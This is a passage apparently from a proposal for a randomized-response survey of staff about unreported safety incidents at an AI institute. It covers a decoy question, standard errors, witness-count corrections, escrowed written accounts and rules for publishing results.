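| Did you see a safety incident that, as far as you know, nobody reported? How many people knew about the latest one? | Garbled |
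| Did you work on Project Heron? (The project doesn't exist.) | Garbled |
| Do you know where to report an incident? | Direct |

The first three questions describe events that staff may not recognise as incidents. The question about the invented project checks for false positives. With 600 respondents, its estimate should be close to zero, and 5% or more would suggest that people are clicking carelessly or don't understand the method.

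In the first survey, the institute could question a random half of the 600 directly and tell them that their answers won't be garbled. If 6% of that half said they had seen an unreported incident, and the estimate for the garbled half was 15%, the 9-point gap would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, so it would probably be real. With only 100 respondents, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. Once the company knows that fear is suppressing answers, it should garble everyone's answers.

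Repeating the survey can weaken the protection. Someone who answers "no" four times has only a 0.16% chance of having all four recorded as "yes", so a manager who could link an employee's records over a year and saw four "yes" answers would know that they were almost certainly not all switched. The same problem arises if one record contains several related answers. The institute should therefore store each answer separately, with no link to the person's other answers or to earlier surveys.

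Several people may describe the same incident, so the number of witnesses isn't the number of incidents. Boudreau and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of Bangladeshi garment workers said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had experienced it. The gap may be partly due to victims staying silent, but it may also be due to many workers witnessing the same few events.

The question about how many people knew can correct for this without any identifying details. If ten people knew about an incident, each account of it counts as a tenth of an incident. Whenever the browser switches a "no" to "yes", it also has to invent a number of witnesses, so suppose it chooses 1, 2, 5 or 10 with equal probability. Take a smaller company where all 200 staff answer and 72 records say "yes", with 18 records for each number. About 32 of the 72 are switched answers, or 8 for each number,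 which leaves 10 real ones for each. The estimated number of unreported incidents is

10 × 1 + 10 × 1/2 + 10 × 1/5 + 10 × 1/10 = 18.

The 40 witnesses saw about 18 different incidents. The switching alone makes the total uncertain by about 7 in either direction. The total will be too low if people saw more than one unreported incident, since they describe only the latest. It will also be wrong if they misjudge how many colleagues knew. If only 60% of staff answered, the institute could divide the total by 0.6, but it should also give upper and lower bounds that allow for the people who didn't answer.

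After the survey, every respondent would see a link to a separate form for written accounts, whatever they had answered. They could send an account to investigators immediately or hold it in escrow until someone else described the same event. If nobody did within 30 days, the institute would ask the respondent whether to send it anyway. The form would warn against using escrow for urgent dangers. If two accounts matched, the institute would merge them into one case but record how many people had written.

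The institute would publish results only for the whole company and for groups of at least 100 respondents. The company should announce in advance what it will do about a bad result. For example, it could promise that if more than 10% of staff say their team dropped or shortened a safety test, outside auditors will compare the planned and completed tests for a random sample of releases.
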